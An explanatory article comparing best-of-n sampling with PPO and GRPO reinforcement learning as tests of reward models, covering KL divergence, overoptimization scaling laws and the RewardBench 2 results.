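# Do best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning outcomes for the same reward model?

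## What are best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and why is one used to forecast the other?

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt, and better answers should get higher scores. Developers build reward models because a language model in training writes far more answers than people could judge. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through rewards for its output instead of copying worked examples.

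A finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt and the user gets only the one with the highest score. The policy never changes. In reinforcement learning, training uses the scores over many rounds to make the policy more likely to write high-scoring answers and less likely to write low-scoring ones. Best-of-n takes much less compute, so developers often test a reward model that way and expect the result to hold for training as well, though sometimes it does not. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward models that did best in best-of-n sampling produced some of the weaker policies when used for reinforcement learning.

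### How a reward model learns to score

The raw material is pairs of answers. Annotators see one prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

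$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁. Training lowers the average of log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the formula gives a 73% probability that an annotator prefers it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

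The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the loss, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the size of the difference isn't needed either, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to find good ones. This is true for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning is more complicated, as a small example shows.

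### One prompt, four answers

The starting policy is the model before reinforcement learning, which developers have usually fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Suppose it writes four answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" Answer A correctly explains that the starch recrystallizes. B gives the same explanation at tedious length, C says drying is the only cause, and D gives a recipe for toast instead of answering the question. The reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5.

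Best-of-n with n = 4 samples the four answers from the fixed policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps A, the one with the highest score. To test the reward model, the experimenter then grades the kept answer using a stand-in for the truth, such as human ratings, an answer key or a larger reward model. The score used to select the answer is the proxy reward, and the grade is the gold reward. The experimenter averages the gold reward over many prompts, often for several values of n.

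Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Liu and colleagues describe as one of the most widely adopted for this purpose. One round of it goes like this:

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. Let these include the four above.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting policy. If answer A has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the log of that ratio is about 3.0. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, A loses 0.15 points and counts as 1.85.
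4. A second learned network, the value model, estimates the reward to expect on this prompt. Say it estimates 0.6. In the first round, when the penalty is still zero, A beats the estimate by 1.4 and D falls short of it by 2.1.
5. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to those gaps. PPO clips the update, so that a single round cannot move an answer's probability very far.

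Then the next round begins, with fresh answers from the changed policy. (Real implementations work token by token; whole answers keep the arithmetic visible.) Over the full run, the quantity that PPO tries to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where π is the current policy and β the penalty coefficient. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of the log ratio from step 3 over the answers the current policy writes, and so it measures how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started. The penalty is there because reward models have flaws, and a policy that drifts far enough will find answers that score well without being good.

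Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Our four scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.27.

| Answer | Score | Best-of-4 | PPO, first round (score − 0.6) | GRPO (gap from average ÷ 1.27) |
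|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | kept | +1.4 | +1.18 |
| B | 1.0 | discarded | +0.4 | +0.39 |
| C | 0.5 | discarded | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| D | −1.5 | discarded | −2.1 | −1.57 |

Best-of-4 uses the score column only to identify A as the top answer, while both training algorithms use every score. If all four scores doubled, best-of-4 would still keep A. In plain PPO, the gaps would also double once the value model had caught up, but the KL penalty would stay the same. GRPO's division cancels a uniform doubling but not a change in relative spacing. If B's score rose to 1.9, GRPO would reinforce the tedious answer almost as strongly as the good one, while best-of-4 would still keep A.

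### Why best-of-n became the stand-in

The practice goes back at least to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which compared three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, by optimizing against each using best-of-n with n up to 2048. The paper calls best-of-n an inefficient way to optimize, but notes that it is simple and does not depend on the scale of the scores.

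Later work relies more on the argument that best-of-n takes less compute. Sun and colleagues compared ways of training reward models across more than 12,000 experimental setups and evaluated them all with best-of-500. They write that PPO would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each setup, which was beyond their resources. They also mention that best-of-n needs no tuning, gives more consistent results, and performed better than PPO in earlier studies. Better performance is a good reason to use best-of-n in a product, but it has no bearing on whether best-of-n predicts PPO's results.

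Much of the saving comes from reuse. The policy writes its answers once, and every reward model under comparison can score the same stored set. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, published such a set, with 2,555 prompts and 32 answers to each. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the whole pipeline from preference pairs to trained policy.) One stored set also yields results for every smaller n, with no further sampling. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) sorts 256 answers per prompt from lowest to highest proxy reward and computes the chance that the answer at rank i would win a random draw of n:

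$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{256}{n}$$

If there were four answers instead of 256, ranked A to D by the reward model, and n were 2, the formula would give A a 1/2 chance of being kept, B 1/3, C 1/6 and D 0. Multiplying each answer's gold reward by its chance and adding the results gives the expected best-of-2 gold reward exactly. The value of n also limits how far selection can shift the distribution of answers from the starting policy's, whichever reward model is used, so comparing reward models at the same n puts equal optimization pressure on each.

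The remaining reason is that reinforcement learning is a noisy test of a reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the trained policy also depends on the algorithm, network architecture, compute budget and other settings, and that nobody knows which of these matter most. A bad policy may therefore result from a bad learning rate rather than a bad reward model. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) say they chose best-of-n over PPO partly because PPO can be unstable and is slower to optimize, but more importantly because best-of-n separates the quality of the reward model from the optimization process.

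This is a fair reason if the aim is to measure the reward model alone, but a weaker one if the aim is to predict a training run, because the prediction must then account for the optimization process. Qin and colleagues themselves list policy drift among the main difficulties of reward modeling, because as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. A best-of-n test does not change the policy, so the reward model never scores answers from a changed policy.

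Researchers still use best-of-n tests as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls best-of-n performance a reliable metric for reward model research. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, puts a best-of-n test on 300 prompts under the heading "Evaluation on RLHF", though it also reports PPO runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) runs a typical recent test, with 1,000 prompts, n from 1 to 405, and a separate reward model as the gold standard. Of the three reward models it compares, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold model scored those picks lowest. A best-of-n test can therefore expose a flawed reward model, but it doesn't by itself show how the flaw would affect a training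 run.

### What the two procedures cost

Malik and colleagues did 17 PPO runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours per reward model. Together the runs took about 13,000 of the project's roughly 55,000 GPU-hours. Training a reward model of the same size took 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, so testing a reward model by PPO took about twelve times as many GPU-hours as one such pass.

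They give no time for their best-of-16 test, but their benchmark timing allows a rough estimate. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes to score the benchmark's 7,000 or so answers. At that pace, scoring the roughly 82,000 stored answers that Frick and colleagues published would take about an hour and a half. The benchmark took around 30 GPU hours for 160 models, which suggests that these times are for something like a single GPU. On that estimate, a PPO run takes around 500 times as much GPU time as a large best-of-n test. The ratio would change with the length of the answers, and it leaves out the compute needed to generate them, which is done only once however many reward models are compared.

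At 768 GPU-hours each, the 12,000 setups of Sun and colleagues would have needed about nine million GPU-hours, or somewhat less because some of their models were smaller. PPO also needs more memory than scoring stored answers, which requires only the reward model. It has to hold the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy at the same time, which puts heavy pressure on GPUs, according to *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025).

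### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Papers on reward models often say that some test "predicts downstream performance". That phrase can cover three different claims.

There is good evidence that a reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-n results. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers with known labels, and the usual score is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the right answer first. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and best-of-16 performance.

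Another claim is that a benchmark score predicts training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tests this with ten reward models of varying quality, produced by flipping different shares of the preference labels. It trains a policy on each and checks whether the reward model's error on a test set tracks the loss in the policy's quality. In an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the judge that was most accurate on a fixed test did not provide the best rewards for training.

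A developer who replaces a training run with a best-of-n test relies on a different claim, that best-of-n results predict training results. Evidence for the two benchmark claims does not establish this, because two measures can each correlate with a benchmark but only weakly with each other. For example, if a benchmark correlates at 0.87 with best-of-n results and at 0.6 with training results, the correlation between best-of-n and training results could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.92. Testing the claim requires running both procedures with the same reward models and comparing the results.

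Some benchmarks add to the confusion by using "best-of-n" as the name of a question format. *RMB* (2024) distinguishes "BoN" items from pairwise items, and RewardBench 2 describes its questions as best-of-4. In RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one right answer to each ordinary question from a set of four, which come mostly from a pool of different models. This does not optimize a policy, so a high score is an ordinary benchmark result. In the 32-answer sets of Frick and colleagues, however, all the answers to a prompt come from one language model, so picking the top-scoring answer is best-of-32, even though the paper presents the result as a benchmark metric.

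## At equal distance from the starting policy, should the two give the same result?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both shift the starting policy's answers toward higher scores, and KL divergence measures how far. At each distance, one distribution of answers has the highest average proxy reward. Reinforcement learning trains the policy toward that distribution, and best-of-n comes close to it without training, so it seems reasonable to expect similar results from the two at equal KL.

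The mathematics largely supports expecting the same proxy reward from both methods at equal distance, but the gold reward can differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the first systematic comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. The results looked much more alike when they compared the two methods at the same proxy reward.

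### The policy that training aims for

For each prompt, PPO's penalized objective has an exact solution, in which β is again the penalty coefficient:

$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call the resulting policy exponentially tilted. It can give the same answers as the starting policy, but each answer's probability changes by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The factor grows faster when β is smaller.

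To see why nothing beats it, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{start}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts a positive amount unless π is the tilted policy, in which case the divergence is zero.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) add a converse in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. If a policy stays within the same KL budget as the tilted policy and its average reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. So if best-of-n achieves nearly the best possible proxy reward for its distance, it must produce nearly the same distribution of answers as an ideal training run. A real PPO run approaches that distribution gradually and may stop well short of it.

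### What best-of-n does to the same answers

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so percentiles describe it more naturally than the scores themselves. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The kept answer lies at or below percentile u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives

$$\text{change in probability at percentile } u = n\,u^{n-1}$$

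With n = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely as under the starting policy. Answers at the 90th percentile become 3.3 times as likely, and answers at the median fall to about a two-thousandth of their original probability.

Suppose the starting policy writes only the four answers about stale bread, each a quarter of the time. Best-of-4 draws four samples independently, so it may miss A, and it selects A with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68.4%. Its distribution is 0.59 nats from the starting policy, the same distance as a tilted policy with β = 0.73.

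| Answer | Score | Starting policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2.0 | 25% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| B (correct but tedious) | 1.0 | 25% | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| C (wrong) | 0.5 | 25% | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| D (off topic) | −1.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Average score | | 0.50 | 1.64 | 1.66 |

The average proxy scores are almost equal, and the two distributions are only 0.02 nats apart. If the gold reward is whether the explanation is correct, best-of-4 gets 93.8% and the tilted policy gets 90.2%, although the tilted policy has a slightly higher proxy reward. So even with perfect optimization, two policies with nearly equal proxy rewards can differ somewhat in gold reward.

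*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for single-step outputs without ties, the two distributions match exactly only when the scores have a ceiling and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution. This is because best-of-n multiplies probabilities by a power of u and tilting multiplies them by an exponential of the score, so the two agree when the logarithm of u is a linear function of the score. For other score distributions, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-n as essentially the policy that reinforcement learning would produce from a transformed reward with the same ranking. The transformation discards the original spacing of the scores, which still affects an actual training run.

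### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the percentile formula. It is the average, over kept answers, of the logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Among kept answers log u averages −1/n, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The reward model doesn't appear in this formula, so even one that scores at random moves the policy this far.

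| n | KL (nats) | √KL | Chance of outscoring a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

For years, papers treated the formula for best-of-n's distance from the starting policy as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that no two samples tie, but a language model has a finite set of answers and may write the same one twice. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which puts it log 2, or about 0.69, nats from the starting policy, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

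For long answers the error is usually tiny. If the starting policy's most likely answer has probability δ, the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16, with no answer likelier than one in 100,000, that is less than 0.005 nats. The error can be larger for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tried prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that the formula was already noticeably too high at n of about 20. Since the true KL is never larger than the formula's value, published curves that rely on the formula can only understate how much best-of-n gains per nat.

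Each additional nat of KL divergence from the starting policy multiplies the number of samples best-of-n needs by about 2.7, so reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because its updates accumulate. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a policy that shifts by 0.1 nats per token moves 30 nats over a 300-token answer. Best-of-n would need about 30 trillion samples to move as far. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, the distance in their training runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

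A penalty does not necessarily keep a run within the range of best-of-n either. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted policy lies 1/(2β²) nats from the start. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, that would be 200 nats. Matching the 1.84 nats of best-of-16 would take a coefficient of about 0.52, roughly ten times larger. An actual run may never reach 200 nats, since training is finite and real scores don't keep rising to twenty standard deviations above the average. Still, a penalty that looks typical can be too weak to keep a run near the distances in the table.

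### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Researchers have measured this in two ways, by win rate and by average reward.

The win rate is the chance that an answer from the new policy outscores a fresh answer from the starting policy. If we draw n + 1 answers from the starting policy, give n to best-of-n and keep one for comparison, each is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate that any policy could reach at the same KL as best-of-n. The optimum is again a tilted policy, but it tilts by percentile instead of raw score. At n = 2, their formulas give 67.6% for the optimum and 66.7% for best-of-n. The gap is largest there and shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point by n = 16.

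This result shows that best-of-n is an efficient optimizer, but it doesn't help predict which reward model would train the better policy. The win rate is measured with the same reward model that selects the answers, so it is n/(n + 1) for every reward model, including one that scores at random. The result also assumes continuous scores without ties, which is harmless for long answers.

For average reward, the best-known result is an equivalence theorem from Yang and colleagues. As answers get longer, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy shrinks to zero. They proved this for a language model that draws each token independently of the earlier ones, a reward that adds up token by token, and an n that grows exponentially with answer length. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token can depend on a fixed number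 of preceding tokens, though the reward must still be a sum of local terms. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score, so neither theorem covers it. Convergence per token also allows the total divergence to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the answer's length.

Small calculations suggest that the two methods agree well on average reward even where the theorems don't apply. Yang and colleagues generated random distributions with more than 1,000 possible outputs and found that best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the difference could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats. For normally distributed scores, the tilted policy gains an average of √(2·KL) standard deviations. At the distance of best-of-16, it gains 1.92, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. At the distance of best-of-1,000, the gains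 are 3.44 and 3.24. In these two cases, best-of-n gets 92 to 94% of the largest possible gain in proxy reward at the same distance.

Beirami and colleagues examined a model with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. The policies produced by best-of-n and the tilted family could be far apart, even though their curves of win rate against KL nearly coincided. Similar win rates at equal KL therefore don't show that the two methods are interchangeable, because a gold reward that distinguishes between the answers could still give them different scores.

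Only some of the theory deals with the gold reward directly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) assumes that the reward model rarely ranks two typical answers from the starting policy in the wrong order. Under that assumption, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal true win rate. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they considered average true reward and used a different measure of reward model error. Sriraman and Block compare best-of-n only with other methods that sample from the fixed starting policy and score the samples, so their result doesn't cover reinforcement learning. They also find that best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors when n is too large.

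### What Gao and colleagues measured

Fitting curves to the gold reward takes many measurements, and human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these proxies, with best-of-n and separately with PPO, and tracked the gold model's score. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

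In both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

The square root has a justification. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) recounts that earlier experiments found reward growing with √KL under both methods, and that later theory proved this rate to be an upper limit. The rest of each formula came from trying different shapes and keeping the ones that fitted. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of best-of-60,000 well. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right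 near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The constants α and β are fitted to each reward model, and β here is not the penalty coefficient. α describes how much gold reward each unit of d adds early on, and β describes how strongly the returns shrink and eventually turn negative. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or an n of about 1,400, and by d = 5 the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and it bends more gently than the best-of-n curve because log d grows much more slowly than d.

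Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so optimization could go further before it did harm. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, so β alone was enough to describe the effect of size. More training data also helped under both methods, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

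Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave very different gold rewards at the same KL from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning needed more KL to improve the policy and more KL to make it worse. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the starting policy, whereas each training step builds on the one before. KL also counts changes that have no effect on the reward. If a policy drifts toward writing "however" instead of "but", it has moved away from its starting point without getting better or worse. A small, well-aimed change, on the other hand, can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

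Gui and colleagues saw a similar result with methods that train directly on preference pairs. Among policies that beat the starting policy about equally often, some wrote answers nearly twice as long as others, and the estimated KL did not reflect this difference well.

Proxy reward was a better common scale than distance. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods had much the same shape. Early in training, though, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, and its gold reward later peaked at a higher level.

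### What the comparison supports as a forecast

In these experiments, changes that made a reward model better for best-of-n, such as more parameters or more data, also made it better for reinforcement learning. A best-of-n test would probably have ranked the reward models in roughly the same order as reinforcement learning did. This is encouraging for a developer deciding whether to double the preference data.

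Best-of-n results are weak evidence of where a reinforcement learning run will peak. A reward model whose gold reward begins to fall at 6 nats from the starting policy under best-of-n may still be improving the policy at 6 nats under reinforcement learning. The proxy reward at the peak would be a better guide than the distance, but it also differs between the two methods.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of reward models. The policy and all the proxies came from the GPT-3 family, and the proxies were trained on labels from the same gold model. They differed in size and in the amount of training data. Developers more often choose between reward models that differ in base model, preference data and training recipe, and a consistent pattern within one family doesn't show that the pattern would hold across those differences.

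The difference in curve shape may not reflect a fundamental difference between the two methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with direct preference optimization and two related algorithms, which learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The distinction between d² and d log d may matter less than the constants, which must be estimated from training runs.

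### Why the gold reward falls

Overoptimization follows from using an imperfect measure as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues distinguish several forms of Goodhart's law, two of which correspond roughly to their two constants.

The milder form comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error. Choosing answers with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for positive errors. If the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. The noise lowers α but cannot make the gold reward fall, because answers with a higher proxy reward are still better on average.

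Gold reward can actually decline only if its relationship to proxy reward changes as optimization proceeds. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in the preference data, a reward model can learn to favor length. This works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure is mainly responsible for β. Rafailov and colleagues name unfamiliar answers as one of the two prevailing explanations for overoptimization. The other is that a reward model may pick up misleading correlations from its training data.

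In the best-of-n experiments, the gold score on a single prompt can change erratically as n increases. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge" at n = 10 and an answer about tornadoes at n between 100 and 1,000. Between those two answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. At n = 30,000 the proxy selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts, and the gold model is itself a reward model that scores some answers oddly.

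A best-of-n test can measure the reward model's noise, because noise is present among the starting policy's ordinary answers, and the measurement should carry over to early training. Failures on unfamiliar answers are harder to forecast, because they depend on which answers the optimizer favors. Best-of-n selects rare, high-scoring answers that the starting policy already writes, while reinforcement learning may lead the policy to write different ones.

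In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not change the gold reward at that KL. The effect was similar to stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

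$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy K nats from one chosen without knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), the familiar square-root law. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the others. The best of 2M draws is on average at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so the gain is limited by the smaller of the two bounds. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more gold reward and risks overoptimization.

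The second ceiling rises slowly. In the most favorable version of their bound, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. Across their settings, a straight line in √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. They could not reliably distinguish this from a straight line in log M for the smallest proxy, but the square root fit better for the two larger ones. The law held even though the gold scores of individual prompts were visibly skewed, which violates its assumption that rewards are normally distributed.

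Aouad and colleagues also ran the test with exponential tilting in place of best-of-n, and the fits were almost the same, at 99.1% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. But the tilting experiment trained no policy. It gave more weight to the higher-scoring answers among the same 8,192 stored ones, which cannot move the distribution by more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats. It therefore compares best-of-n with the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning objective, restricted to answers that the starting policy had already written. Aouad and colleagues list tests with real policy training as future work.

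Their study confirms the square-root rise and explains how preference data limits it. It adds no evidence about the difference that Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and PPO in 2022.

### What a fixed set of answers leaves out

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy writes a strange answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a billion, however high it scores. Tilting has no such cap. At a penalty coefficient of 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds relative to another's by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a strange answer that scores far enough above the others could in principle become the usual one.

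Training can make a policy produce answers that it would almost never have sampled at the start. Suppose a reward model scores bullet points slightly too highly. Early updates make answers with a few bullet points more common. The next batch then contains some answers with many, and if those score higher, the policy shifts further toward them. With each batch, the answers become less like the ones in a best-of-n test. The tilted policy describes where this process would end under perfect optimization, but not which answers the policy would produce along the way or where a finite run would stop.

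Training also makes answers to different prompts affect each other, because every update changes weights that all prompts share. Rewarding a confident tone on one prompt can change the tone on all the others, including those where the reward model scores cautious answers higher. In the theory, each prompt is a separate problem. The same is true of best-of-n, where choosing an answer about bread has no effect on answers about tax law.

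A best-of-n test can easily miss a flaw of this kind. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a type of bad answer that the starting policy writes once in 100,000 attempts. A best-of-16 test on 1,000 prompts samples 16,000 answers and would most likely include none of this type. A training run that samples 300,000 answers would produce about three at the starting rate, and each one would make similar answers more likely in the next batch.

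## What happened when RewardBench 2 ran both on the same 17 reward models?

Malik and colleagues ran both best-of-16 and PPO with the same 17 reward models and the same starting policy. The reward models differed in base model, preference data and training settings, unlike those Gao and colleagues tested.

The two reward models with the lowest best-of-16 scores also produced the two worst policies. Among the other 15, best-of-16 scores predicted policy performance poorly. The three reward models with the highest scores produced three of the six worst policies.

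### The benchmark and the best-of-16 test

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (answering the question that was asked) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests that people made to chatbots, so they are unlikely to have been seen by a reward model already or to overlap with the evaluations used later. Random guessing averages 25% on ordinary four-answer questions. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, by more than the spread among the right answers' scores. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

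The best-of-16 test used Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open language models trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The SFT model has been through only the first stage. Malik and colleagues chose it over stronger models because its 16 answers to a prompt varied more in quality.

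The prompts came from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (math problems), HumanEval+ (programming), IFEval (following exact instructions), BigBenchHard (reasoning), PopQA (factual recall) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). Each of 113 reward models scored the same stored answers.

The correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results comes from this test and includes no PPO results. The abstract describes the benchmark as "highly correlated with downstream performance", so a reader could easily mistake 0.87 for evidence about PPO, or about how well best-of-n and PPO agree.

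The factuality domain had the highest correlation with the best-of-16 average. The math domain predicted GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. The focus and ties domains had lower correlations, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven evaluations not directly testing those skills.

### The PPO runs

PPO started from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT policy. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data, the KL penalty coefficient was 0.05, and the learning rate fell linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁷. Malik and colleagues averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks. For each reward model, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of training settings.

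The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the Tulu preference pairs without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. A useful reward model should therefore lift the policy well above 54, and one that lifts it to 60 does about as well as DPO, which is simpler.

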